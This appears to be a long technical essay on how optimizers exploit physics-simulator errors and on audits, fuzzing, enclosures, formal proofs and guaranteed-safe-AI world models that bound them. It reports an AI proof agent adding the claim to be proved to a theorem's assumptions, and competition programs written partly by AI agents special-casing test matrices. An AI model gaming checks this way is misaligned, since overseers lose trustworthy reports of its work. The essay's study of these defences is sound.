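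In one experiment, a person moved the handle against a very stiff virtual block at about 200 mm/s. Without the controller, the first two bounces absorbed energy, but later ones generated it and the handle kept oscillating. With the controller, the contact settled after about 13 bounces.

The controller did not act until after the eighth bounce, because later energy gains first had to offset the energy absorbed earlier. A simulator audit has the same weakness. If the 20 kg robot spends half its time in the air, semi-implicit Euler removes about 0.48 joules per second. After five seconds, the robot could gain 2.4 joules elsewhere before the net energy change rose above zero.

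Hannaford and colleagues addressed this by resetting the total whenever the force stayed below 0.2 newtons for 10 ms, which suggested that the handle had left the block. The contact then settled in about eight bounces. The thresholds needed tuning because some settings made the handle feel sluggish in open space and others never triggered a reset. *Characterization of Real-time Haptic Feedback from Multimodal Neural Network-based Force Estimates* (2021) uses a simpler method that adds up only the last ten measurements.

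Both methods would give an optimizer a renewable allowance. If the audit tolerates 0.05 joules between resets, an agent can gain nearly that much, lift its feet for 10 ms and start again. An allowance of 1 mJ per ten steps still adds up to 1 joule in ten seconds. A safer total forgets losses but never gains:

*S′ = max(0, S + R)*

Here *S* is the total so far, and the auditor rejects the run if *S* exceeds a limit. The table compares the options for a ten-second run at 1,000 steps a second.

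| Limit | Free energy an agent can gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mJ per step | 10 J | Small gains add up |
| 0.05 mJ gain or 1 mJ loss per step | 0.5 J | Rejects ordinary springs |
| 0.05 J in total | 0.05 J plus any earlier losses | Losses become credit |
| 0.05 J in a total that never falls below zero | 0.05 J at a time | Gains and losses can alternate |

The last option can still be exploited. A robot could gain 0.05 joules at every takeoff and lose it through numerical damping at every landing, so it would use a joule of spurious energy over 20 hops. Random errors also make this total rise over time, because it ignores some of the losses that would cancel them. The designer then has to raise the limit or subtract a small amount from the total at every step, which lets an agent gain that much per step without it being counted.

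### A docking simulator that added energy

Passivity observers have also detected free energy in a simulator built partly from hardware. The German Aerospace Center tests satellite docking with an industrial robot arm that presses a probe against a metal sheet. A program uses the measured force to calculate how a floating satellite would move, and the arm makes that motion 16 ms late. As with a stiff controller, this delay adds energy.

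Zebenay, Boge and colleagues (2013), in *Analytical and experimental stability investigation of a hardware-in-the-loop satellite docking simulator*, set the satellite's mass to 63.2 kg and let it approach at 21 mm/s. It bounced back at 26.5 mm/s. The observer recorded an energy gain of about 6 mJ, mostly around the moment when the arm reversed direction. The speeds imply a gain of about 8 mJ, so the observer's reading had the correct sign but only roughly the correct size. With added damping of 40 newton-seconds per meter, the gain was almost zero, and with 70 the contact lost energy.

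The two speeds alone would have exposed the error, but only after the contact had ended. A follow-up, *Modeling, Stability Analysis, and Testing of a Hybrid Docking Simulator* (2014), points out that an observer can adjust the damping during contact. A physics simulator could similarly remove spurious energy as soon as it appears, so an agent would have little to gain from it. But the damping required grows sharply as the body slows. Hannaford and colleagues saw their controller's output become noisy at low speeds.

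### Fuzzing physics engines

An audit covers only the motions it is run on. Fuzzing supplies more motions by running a program on thousands of automatically generated inputs and checking each result. In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) applied fuzzing to four physics engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. They ran 10,000 inputs in each of eight settings, such as bouncing balls and a robot arm, and 5,932 of the 80,000 inputs triggered an error.

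PhyFu uses two tests, neither of which checks energy. The first looks for two different starting states that lead to the same final state under the same forces, which should not happen without friction. Friction would spoil the test because two boxes that start in different places can slide to a stop at the same spot. The second test checks the gradients, which these engines compute to show how a small change in the starting state affects the final state. PhyFu shifts the starting state slightly and checks whether following the gradients leads back to the original final state.

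Explicit Euler creates energy when it simulates a spring, but it would still pass the first test because it pushes different starting states further apart. In most of the settings, the errors also mainly involved gradients, which evolution and other black-box searches don't use. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many exploits the engines contained.

The number of flagged inputs is also not a count of separate bugs. By publication, Xiao and colleagues and the engines' developers had traced seven bugs and fixed two. The researchers set the thresholds by hand and list 341 of the flagged inputs as possible false alarms.

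An optimizer could have exploited one of the traced bugs. When several objects collided at once, Nimble applied each collision impulse twice. Xiao and colleagues write that this doubled the total momentum, but if the impulses on each pair of objects are equal and opposite, doubling them doesn't change the total. Suppose a 1 kg ball moving at 1 m/s hits an identical ball at rest. The first should stop and the second should move off at 1 m/s. With the impulse doubled, the first bounces back at 1 m/s and the second leaves at 2 m/s. The total momentum is unchanged, but the energy has grown from 0.5 to 2.5 joules, so an energy check would catch this error and a momentum check could miss it.

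PhyFu favors inputs far from those that have already behaved correctly, which typically raised the number of errors found by 30 to 40%. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) argues that such methods still miss complicated failures that develop while a program runs. An optimizer that controls a body for thousands of steps is well placed to find these failures.

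### An adversary limited to legal commands

RoboWorld, the set of 25 simulations that Aggarwal and Welleck had AI agents build, comes closer to testing what a trained policy could do. It requires that no sequence of permitted robot commands cause invalid numbers or physically impossible states, because a policy could learn to exploit such faults during reinforcement learning. An adversarial agent reads each simulation's code and searches for commands that do so. The agent can't place objects inside each other or edit their speeds, so a policy could in principle reach any defect it finds.

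In the football simulation, the agent found that if a robot pushed the ball into the turf, the turf could launch it at high speed with no robot touching it. An energy residual would have shown this immediately. The sauce that floated at counter height is harder to catch because its energy stays constant. A momentum check would catch it only if the log recorded no force holding the sauce up. The sauce that leaked through the wall of a pan could have passed both checks.

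Other auditing agents found errors that no check of mechanical conservation would catch. In the welding simulation, a loose bracket moved, but the heat calculation kept a copy of it at the starting position, so the torch welded a bracket that was no longer there. Some solid-looking objects passed the audits and appeared in the images although nothing could collide with them. After that discovery, the agents' shared notes included a rule to count a part as present only once a physical test showed it acting on another body. Conservation checks can cover more than mechanics. In a chemistry simulation, the agents checked that the liquid kept its volume and that the amounts of each chemical added up.

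The adversary found defects in about three quarters of the simulations, but this is little evidence of how many remained after the repairs. It looked for energy blow-ups and impossible motion, so it might have missed a modest energy gain at every step. Aggarwal and Welleck do not report training a policy by reinforcement learning in the repaired simulations, which would be a harder test. A designer could also reward an agent for the energy residual before real training begins. That search would look for small, repeatable gains as well as explosions, but it would still miss every error that leaves the residual at zero.

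## Can a proof bound a simulator's numerical error?

An audit or an adversarial search covers only the motions someone tried, and an optimizer may find others. A proof can cover every motion by showing that the error stays below a stated bound for every starting state and every command the simulator permits. Such a bound is usually much larger than the typical error because it has to cover the worst case. But an optimizer looks for the worst case, so a loose bound that always holds can be more useful than a small average error.

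### One step with intervals

A simulator can get a proven bound on its numerical error by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. It keeps an enclosure, a set that provably contains the true state. In interval arithmetic, the simplest method, the enclosure is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each variable.

Suppose a 1 kg mass sits on a spring with *w* = 10 rad/s, and a motor can push it either way with up to 1 newton. The mass starts between 49 and 51 mm from its resting point, with a velocity between −0.01 and 0.01 m/s. The time step is 10 ms.

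The program first needs a box of positions and velocities that the mass can't leave during the 10 ms step. It guesses a position between 48 and 52 mm and a velocity between −0.08 and 0.02 m/s. Within those ranges, the spring and motor together give an acceleration between −6.2 and −3.8 m/s². These bounds would keep the velocity between −0.072 and 0.01 m/s and the position between 48.2 and 51.2 mm during the step. Both ranges lie inside the guessed ones, which proves that the mass can't leave the box.

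The program can now compute a tighter box for the end of the step:

*v′* = [−0.01, 0.01] + 0.01 × [−6.2, −3.8] = [−0.072, −0.028] m/s

*x′* = [49, 51] + [−0.1, 0.1] + [−0.31, −0.19] = [48.59, 50.91] mm

In the second line, the middle term is the distance covered at the starting velocity, and the last term is the effect of the acceleration. The program rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the box also covers the program's rounding errors. The result holds for every motor command up to 1 newton, even one that changes during the step. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, in *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods*, extend this kind of guarantee to more accurate integrators by bounding the error that any Runge-Kutta method makes in one step.

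A designer could score an agent by the worst state in the enclosure, such as the one where it traveled the shortest distance. Numerical errors would widen the enclosure and lower the score, but they could not raise it above what the exact equations allow. CENIC only estimates its error, so it can't guarantee this.

### Why the boxes swell

With the motor off, the set of possible states keeps its size. In a plot of *wx* against *v*, it only rotates. But a rotated square doesn't fit into an upright box of the same size, so the program has to draw a larger box around it, and then rotate that larger box in the next step. This swelling is the wrapping effect. If the box starts as a square in this plot, each step multiplies its width by

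cos(*hw*) + sin(*hw*)

For this spring the factor is about 1.095. Over a full cycle of 63 steps, a box 1 mm wide grows to about 30 cm, although the true uncertainty is still 1 mm. Halving the time step widens the final box to about 40 cm, because the program redraws it twice as often.

Zonotopes reduce the problem because the program can rotate them without making them larger. A zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a center point and adding a list of arrows, each scaled by any factor between −1 and 1. To turn the shape, the program rotates every arrow. However, new uncertainty, such as uncertainty in the motor's force, adds arrows at every step, and the program eventually has to merge some of them, which makes the shape slightly larger.

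Taylor models instead express the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval that covers the polynomial's error, and only that interval can widen. The polynomial also keeps track of quantities that appear more than once. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts *x − x* between −1 and 1, while a Taylor model gives zero.

Neither method helps if the true states spread apart, as they do when a tiny difference decides whether a foot catches an edge. An enclosure then has to grow as fast as they separate. Long simulations of chaotic systems still tend to give the right averages, so a gait's average speed may be correct even when nobody can prove it. *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE* (Corless, 2025) describes the reason these averages tend to be right as an open problem.

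### What the tools can handle

Several programs compute enclosures. CAPD is a C++ library that mathematicians use for proofs about dynamical systems. Flow* uses Taylor models, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, relies heavily on zonotopes. Developers compare such tools each year in a friendly competition.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives this year's results for linear systems, in which forces are proportional to positions and velocities. CORA and another tool, JuliaReach, took part. The table shows some of the largest problems.

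| System | Variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 125,000 | 20 minutes | 53 minutes, checking separate instants only |
| Heat spreading through a block | 1,000,000 | Not solved | Not solved |
| Beam with a constant load | 2,000 | 37 s | 4 s |
| Beam with a load that can change at any moment | 2,000 | 68 s | 14 minutes |
| Randomly generated system | 5,000 | 27 s | Not solved |

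The beam with a changing load is the closest case to an agent choosing its own forces. The result covers every possible pattern of load, but only within 1% of the load's normal value and for a hundredth of a second of simulated time. JuliaReach's large heat result does not cover what happens between the instants it checks, and an ordinary collision check has the same gap.

Nonlinearity and contact are bigger obstacles for a simulated humanoid than the number of variables, since it has only about 50 positions and velocities. The tool can move each arrow of a zonotope exactly in a linear system, but a robot's joints make its equations nonlinear, which bends the set of possible states into shapes that zonotopes fit poorly. Contact also makes the forces jump. Tools for nonlinear systems are sensitive to the size of the starting set and often need an expert to tune them. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category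 Report*, the companion report on nonlinear systems, Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) report on six tools applied to seven problems, only two of which involve abrupt switches in the dynamics.

### Proving a program accurate before it runs

Computing enclosures slows every simulation. The alternative is to prove once, in advance, that a particular program is accurate. Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, did this for a short C program that simulates a spring with *w* = 1 rad/s. The program uses leapfrog (Störmer–Verlet) integration in single precision and takes 1,000 steps of 1/32 s, or about five cycles. They wrote the proof in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every logical step.

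They proved four things separately:

- The C program performs exactly the floating-point operations that the method prescribes.
- Rounding adds an error of at most *r* = 0.00000014 per step.
- The finite step adds an error of at most *h*³, or about 0.00003, per step.
- Each step magnifies earlier errors by a factor of at most *s* = 1.0000038.

If the mass starts at a distance of 1, the total error in position and velocity after 1,000 steps is therefore at most

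*(h³ + r)(1 + s + s² + … + s⁹⁹⁹) ≤ 0.0308*

The finite step accounts for 0.0306 of the 0.0308 bound, and rounding for only 0.00014. The true error can be calculated for a spring, and it is about 0.0013 at the end of the run, so the bound is about 24 times the true error. The bound still limits how much energy numerical error can add, because a state within 0.0308 of the true one can have at most about 6% too much energy.

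The bound on rounding error depends on how large the numbers get, which in turn depends on the errors. To resolve this circularity, Kellison and Appel assumed that position and velocity never exceed 1.0041, then proved step by step that this holds for the whole run.

The final bound covers one spring, one starting state and no motor. A simulation in which an agent pushes the mass would need a new theorem. Kellison and Appel write that reusing their proof for another equation or integrator would take substantial effort.

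An earlier proof covers a more complicated system. Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012), in *Trusting Computations*, verified a C program that simulates waves, such as those on a vibrating string. The program divides the string into cells of length Δ*x* and advances time by Δ*t*. The proof requires

*c* Δ*t* / Δ*x* < 1

where *c* is the wave speed, so a wave must not cross a whole cell in one step. If the wave is also smooth enough, halving both Δ*x* and Δ*t* cuts the bound on the discretization error to about a quarter. Part of the argument uses a version of the energy that the formula conserves exactly when no outside force acts, much like the modified energy of semi-implicit Euler.

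For a wave no higher than 1, the rounding error after *k* steps is at most

*78 × 2⁻⁵³ (k + 1)(k + 2)*

After 1,000 steps this is about 9 billionths. A simpler analysis gives a bound that doubles at every step and exceeds the height of the wave after about 50 steps, so Boldo and colleagues had to prove that most of the rounding errors cancel. They proved one lemma in this part only on paper because checking it by computer would have taken too much work. They also avoided the Lax equivalence theorem, the usual way to prove such results, because it was too hard to formalize. *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes* (2021) later formalized it.

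Fabian Immler used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the solver itself correct. The user supplies an equation, and the solver chooses the time steps and returns an enclosure. According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026), the enclosure accounts for both discretization and rounding. Immler used the solver to verify the numerical part of Warwick Tucker's computer-assisted solution to Smale's 14th problem. The problem asks whether the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, are as chaotic as simulations suggest, and Tucker proved that they are.

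A solver like Immler's does not need a new proof for every equation, but its enclosures can still become too wide to be useful. *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report* (Chen, Althoff and Immler, 2017) compared Immler's solver with CORA and Flow*. The solver competed again in 2020 but was not among the six nonlinear tools in 2026.

### What floating-point tools prove

Some tools analyze only the arithmetic. Fountoulakis and colleagues list Gappa, FPTaylor, Daisy and PRECiSA, which handle fixed sequences of operations and, in some cases, loops with a fixed limit. The user declares a range for each input. The tool computes the range of every intermediate result, which can show that nothing overflows, and then adds up the largest rounding error each operation could make. Gappa also produces a proof that Coq can check. Boldo and colleagues used Gappa to show that their wave program never overflows.

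The bound depends heavily on the declared ranges. If a body stays within 10 m of the origin, such a tool can prove that rounding in single precision shifts its position by at most 0.0005 mm per step. If the body may travel 1,000 km, the bound rises to 3.1 cm, and the designer would know from this that a slow body might not move at all.

PRECiSA can also bound the error when rounding changes which branch of a program runs. This is useful for a simulator, where a rounding error can decide whether two bodies count as touching.

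### The swimmers and the brakes

A floating-point tool would not have caught Sims's twitching swimmers, because their free energy did not come from rounding. A proof like Kellison and Appel's would have exposed the problem, but only to someone who read the bound. For a spring simulated using explicit Euler with a 10 ms step, the same kind of argument bounds the error after one second at about 0.5% of the starting amplitude if the spring's angular frequency is 1 rad/s, and at about six times that amplitude if it is 20 rad/s. The second bound is correct but useless as a guarantee. A theorem covering every creature would have to include a limit on the fastest motion that evolution could produce, which would have drawn attention to light, strongly driven limbs.

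An enclosure would have worked more directly. If a 10-newton muscle pushes a 0.1 kg flipper, explicit Euler misplaces the flipper by 5 mm in each 10 ms step. The enclosure would have to include the flipper's true position, so scoring each creature by the slowest speed the enclosure allows would remove the advantage of twitching. Swimmers are an easier case than walkers because they don't touch the ground. But for creatures with many joints, the enclosure would probably become so wide within seconds that every such creature would score badly.

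Feldt's brake example suits floating-point tools better. Some of the evolved programs could use exponentials, which can overflow, so a tool could not have proved those programs free of overflow. Checking every evolved program would be slow, but Feldt could instead have tried to prove that the simulator handles every possible brake command. That proof would have failed on a command of NaN, and the obvious fix, accepting only commands within the brake's real range, would have stopped the exploit. Interval arithmetic would also have caught the exploit, because the sine of a number between 10³⁰⁸ and infinity lies between −1 and 1, so the program would have returned that range instead of NaN.

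### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs were rare in numerical software because they took so much work. AI agents have reduced that work. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) gave agents pen-and-paper proofs and asked for versions in Lean, another proof assistant. GPT-6 Astra took ten minutes to prove the accuracy of two standard formulas for approximating derivatives on a grid. For a method that solves large systems of equations, Claude proved 8 of 11 results in three hours, and Aristotle, a specialized mathematics system, proved the other three in six hours.

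Claude had more trouble with a proof about rounding errors in a long sum. The original proof assumed that no overflow occurs, and Claude formalized this by using a number format with unlimited range, where overflow is impossible. The correct theorem uses actual floating-point numbers and requires the result to stay finite. Claude got the proof right only after five rounds of corrections, though it would have seemed correct much earlier if the only test had been whether Lean accepted it.

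An agent that writes proofs is also an optimizer, scored by whether Lean accepts them. Without explicit instructions, Claude sometimes added the inequality it was supposed to prove to the theorem's assumptions. Tekriwal and colleagues conclude that experts should be responsible for the specification and check every formal statement, while agents write the proofs.

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents work through a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. The agents completed proofs for 84 of its 175 statements. A language model then compared formal statements with the book and judged that 42% of them did not match it. For example, one theorem in the book covers matrices of any size, but the agents proved it only for sizes one to seven. Two of the researchers rechecked 20 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two,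 the model had wrongly rejected a faithful statement, so 42% is probably slightly too high.

Fountoulakis and colleagues are using AI agents to build a much larger library, with 1.7 million lines of Lean. It covers rounding errors, matrix algorithms and conditions on the time step like the one in the wave proof. Agents that didn't write a given statement compare it with its source before work on the proof begins. When the library already contained a useful result, agents proved new theorems in less than half the time. But one 13-hour run still cost about $1,300, and working through a single book takes months.

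Reducing the work a proof takes could make it practical to prove a new bound whenever developers change an integrator or a robot's joints, which would address the main drawback of Kellison and Appel's approach. It wouldn't tighten a loose bound or show that the equations describe the real world. An optimizer could still exploit any effect that a theorem assumes is absent.

Fountoulakis and colleagues' own bounds, for example, still assume that nothing overflows or underflows. The researchers also audited a public competition for fast matrix programs, in which some participants had used AI coding agents. The winning program ran 107 times as fast as the standard routine and passed all the competition's accuracy tests, but it failed 155 of 1,050 new test cases, all of which the standard routine passed. Four of the top five programs contained special code for the kinds of matrices used in the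 tests. A proved error bound would also cover new matrices, but only those that met its assumptions. On some matrices with redundant columns, the winning program returned infinite or NaN values, which the library's bounds do not yet cover.

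## What else must a formal world model contain?

Because a bound on numerical error doesn't show that the equations fit the world, proving something about a real robot also takes a formal world model, a mathematically precise description of how the world responds to actions. For each state *s* and permitted action *a*, the model gives a set of possible next states, *F*(*s*, *a*). That set has to include whatever the real world does:

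*real next state ∈ F(s, a)*

Suppose a ball hits a fixed floor at 3 m/s. A simulator returns one rebound speed, such as 2 m/s. A formal model might allow every speed from 0 to 3 m/s, which covers any floor that adds no energy.

If inclusion holds for every step, it holds for a whole run, because the program can apply *F* to every state in the current set and collect the results. The set may also contain outcomes that never happen. These extra outcomes can make a proof harder or impossible, but they can't help an agent, because the proof must hold for every member of the set. A missing outcome is more dangerous, because an optimizer may find a behavior that leads to it.

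### Guaranteed safe AI

The research proposal called guaranteed safe AI depends on what its world model includes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. The world model describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err toward including too much.

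The model can be coarse. It might record a robot's position only to the nearest centimeter, so that many real states match one model state. Dalrymple and colleagues call a model a sound abstraction if, whenever a real state matches a model state, every real state that could come next matches a state the model allows next.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the safety proof holds in every possible world. A learned simulator is at level 1, a model that experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved to be a sound abstraction of physical laws is at level 4. An ordinary physics engine doesn't fit this scale well, because experts can audit its equations but it returns a single next state with no range of uncertainty.

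When nobody can prove inclusion, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest counting the doubt. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a behavior proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

Over the 5,000 steps of a ten-second walk, an *ε* of one in a million gives a guarantee of 99.5%, but an *ε* of one in a thousand gives less than 1%. An *ε* measured on ordinary motion may also be far too low for motion that a search has selected.

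### The present state of Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program based on these ideas. It began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, especially when controlling physical systems.

The program changed course in November 2025. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose AI models had improved so fast that paying a team to develop specialized ones no longer seemed worthwhile. In May 2026 the program's director, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from that work into open-source tools for writing and checking formal models. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and possible later ones include robots in human environments.

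The inclusion requirement remained after the change. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theory teams' goal as being able to model and "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains. But starting with cybersecurity delays the test that matters most for physics simulators, because a firewall follows rules that people wrote down and its model doesn't need to approximate friction or water.

### A sliding rod with no next state

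Faithful code isn't enough to model contact. A program can follow the laws of rigid bodies and Coulomb friction exactly and still reach a state where those laws give no answer, or several. This is called the Painlevé paradox, after the French mathematician Paul Painlevé, who began writing about it in 1895.

Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, explain it with a rod whose lower tip slides along the floor. Suppose the tip moves ahead of the rod's center, like chalk pushed across a blackboard. The floor pushes up on the tip with a force *N*, which lifts the rod. But the push also produces friction, which drags the tip backward and turns the rod so that the tip digs in. The tip's upward acceleration is

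*b + p N / m*

where *b* is the acceleration the tip would have without the floor, *m* is the rod's mass, and

*p = 1 + (ℓ² / r²) cos θ (cos θ − μ sin θ)*

Here *θ* is the angle between the rod and the floor, *μ* is the friction coefficient, and *ℓ* is the distance from the tip to the center of mass. The radius of gyration, *r*, measures how far the mass is spread from that center.

Normally *p* is positive, so a harder push lifts the tip, and some value of *N* keeps it exactly on the floor. With enough friction *p* becomes negative, and a harder push drives the tip down. The table applies the formula to a uniform 1 kg rod, 1 m long, at about 63 degrees to the floor.

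| Friction coefficient | Rotation | What the laws allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | One answer: the floor pushes with 9.8 newtons |
| 1.5 | None | No answer: the tip accelerates into the floor, and any push makes it worse |
| 1.5 | 5 rad/s | Two answers: the tip lifts off, or it stays down under a push of about 6.9 newtons |

For a uniform rod, the paradox needs a friction coefficient above 4/3, which is unusually high. Champneys and Várkonyi point out that an uneven rod needs less. With *k* = (*r*/*ℓ*)², the lowest threshold over all angles is 2√(*k*(1 + *k*)), which is only 0.41 when *r* is a fifth of *ℓ*. A heavy, compact body on a long, light leg has a small *r*/*ℓ*, and a search over body shapes could easily produce one.

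Such a state is possible but can be hard to reach. A falling uniform rod lifts off before reaching it unless the friction coefficient exceeds about 1.54, and even then only a narrow range of starting motions leads to it. Motors may make the state easier to reach. *The Geometry of the Painlevé Paradox* (2021) cites experimental evidence of the paradox in a robotic system, and Champneys and Várkonyi connect the paradox with the juddering of pushed chalk.

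Real chalk always does something, so the theory is at fault. The case with no answer is more dangerous for a proof. If the set of next states is empty, any claim about all its members is true, including the claim that the robot never falls. A verifier could therefore approve a behavior because the model gives no next state for it. In the case with two answers, the solver picks one, and an optimizer can come to depend on that choice.

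Le Lidec and colleagues note that with many contacts, different combinations of forces can produce the same motion, as when a four-legged table shares its weight among its legs. This ambiguity is harmless unless the specification limits the load on a single leg.

Kurtz and Castro describe two ways to get an answer every time. Time-stepping engines can let velocities jump within a step. Their own method, CENIC, lets contacts deform slightly and smooths the friction law, so the state always determines the forces. But a unique answer may still be wrong. Champneys and Várkonyi argue that the paradox marks extremely sensitive states, where tiny details of the materials can determine the outcome. A model with one fixed stiffness gives only one outcome, while inclusion requires the outcomes for every stiffness the real materials might have.

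### Models that allow several outcomes

*Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact* (Halm and Posa, 2021) describes a contact model that returns a set of possible outcomes. In one example, a phone falls flat and two of its corners hit the ground almost together. The phone may come to rest. But if one corner hits first and sticks, the phone rotates until the other corner hits, then pivots on that corner while the first lifts off. If the corners hit in the opposite order, the result is the mirror image.

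When several impacts happen almost at once, a difference too small to measure decides their order, and the order can change the outcome. Simulators commonly pick one order by a rule of thumb. Halm and Posa warn that methods that learn or plan in a simulator may unwittingly rely on the resulting outcome. Adding a little noise around one prediction doesn't solve this, because the possible outcomes can be far apart.

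Their model replaces the usual equation of motion with a differential inclusion, which gives a set of permitted rates of change instead of a single rate. They prove that a solution always exists and that every series of impacts ends in finite time. They approximate the set of outcomes by random sampling and bound the probability of missing part of it. The samples all lie inside the set, so a verifier would have to enlarge each one by the permitted error to cover the gaps.

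The number of samples needed can grow quickly with the number of uncertain inputs. For example, one general bound applies to a box of uncertain inputs. If the required accuracy divides each input's range into ten parts, the bound for 99% confidence is about 920 samples with two inputs and about 138,000 with four.

Another approach avoids sampling. A hybrid system combines smooth motion with sudden jumps, and KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from Carnegie Mellon University, can prove properties of such systems without simulating them. A standard example is a ball dropped from height *H*. Each bounce reverses its velocity and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, which may differ every time. At height *x* and speed *v*, the ball always satisfies

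*g x + v² / 2 ≤ g H*

Flight leaves the left side unchanged and a bounce can't increase it, so the ball never rises above *H*. The proof doesn't use time steps, so it has no discretization error. For a robot with many joints and contacts, though, finding a condition like this can be very hard. The proof also assumes that the floor stays still. If the floor is moving up when the ball hits it, the ball can rise higher than *H*.

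### Bounding what the model leaves out

A numerical proof would not reveal that a simulator is missing a motor limit. One such omission let a simulated motor deliver 40 newton-meters at 30 rad/s, when the real motor could deliver only 10 newton-meters. On a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², the simulated motor adds 4 rad/s in 10 ms and the real one about 1. An enclosure around the simulated speed can be numerically correct and still not contain the real speed. The designer could make the enclosure contain the real speed by allowing any torque from 0 to 40 newton-meters, but would first have to realize that the motor might deliver less than 40.

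A designer who suspects an omission can bound its effect in several ways. Take a 10 kg cart that travels at 1 m/s toward a wall and brakes with 20 newtons. The model leaves out slopes, drafts and trailing cables. A worst-case disturbance set replaces all of these with an unknown push of up to *D* newtons, which may change at any moment. The cart has 5 joules of kinetic energy, so its guaranteed stopping distance in meters is

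*5 / (20 − D)*

| Largest push allowed in the model | Guaranteed stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 0 newtons | 0.25 m |
| 5 newtons | 0.33 m |
| 15 newtons | 1 m |
| 19 newtons | 5 m |
| 20 newtons | None |

Every row is sound if the real push stays within that row's limit. But at 20 newtons the verifier can't approve any movement toward the wall, even if the real push never exceeds 2, so the proof is sound but useless. The same could happen with people nearby. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model a person as a set of possible behaviors instead of predicting one, and a person can easily push a cart with 20 newtons.

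A set that is too small is worse. An agent rewarded for speed will brake as late as the proof allows, leaving no margin. If the model allows for a push of 5 newtons and the real push is 8, a cart that starts braking 0.33 m from the wall hits it at about 0.45 m/s.

When a push comes from a source with limited energy, unlike wind or a person, accounting for that energy can give a tighter bound. If the only unmodeled force comes from a stretched cable that stores 1 joule, the brake has to absorb at most 6 joules, and the cart stops within 0.3 m however hard the cable pulls.

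A measured error bound comes from tests. If the push stays below 5 newtons in 300 test stops, the designer can be 95% confident that the push exceeds 5 newtons in fewer than 1% of stops like those tested. Such evidence can stop applying when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's safety record, which may no longer apply if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. An optimizer can also change the conditions, for example by choosing a route where the cable snags.

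Restricting the permitted actions makes the problem easier without knowing more about the disturbance. At half the speed, the cart has a quarter of the kinetic energy, so it stops within 0.25 m even with a 15-newton push. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to physics in general, where the specification can require the system to stay within the conditions where the theory is known to be accurate.

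Ammann describes a further safeguard for physical systems, in which a runtime monitor checks the main controller and a backup controller can take over. Suppose the monitor compares the cart's motion with a model that allows for a push of up to 5 newtons. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the cart should have slowed by at least 0.15 m/s, but under the 8-newton push it has slowed by only 0.12 m/s. If a sensor can detect this difference, it reveals that the model left something out, and a backup brake of 25 newtons can still stop the cart in time. The monitor can work without identifying the cause of the push, but only if the error shows up early enough to correct.

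The table matches the main kinds of simulator error with the guarantees available.

| Kind of error | Guarantee | What it assumes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation bug | Proof that the code matches its specification | The specification is right | Errors in the specified methods and equations |
| Energy created by the integrator | Structure-preserving integrator | Conditions such as a fixed time step | Errors in timing and position |
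| Other effects of finite steps | Enclosure or proved error bound | Limits on forces and frequencies | Bounds too wide to use |
| Rounding and overflow | Proved range for every result | Inputs within declared ranges | Badly chosen tolerances |
| Missed collisions | Check of the whole path | Bodies that start apart, with accurate shapes | Wrong forces after contact |
| Contact with several outcomes | Set-valued model | Rigid bodies and Coulomb friction | Bending and wear |
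| Simplified fluids and materials | Measured error bound | New motions that resemble the tested ones | Untested shapes and motions |
| Missing motor limits and other omissions | Disturbance set, energy budget or restricted actions | A bound that covers the real effect | Effects nobody thought of |

### Can anyone build such a model?

Supporters point to domains that people design and control. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate below 0.4% per decade. Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, describes engineering as a stack of models in which each layer justifies the one above. In a chip, digital logic rests on a physical layout, which rests on electrodynamics. A robot's torque limits could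 similarly rest on a model of its motors.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. Finally, they say that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate enough models are possible. This last argument seems weaker to me, because a plan succeeds if the planner is right about the path it chose, whereas inclusion has to hold for every permitted action in every state.

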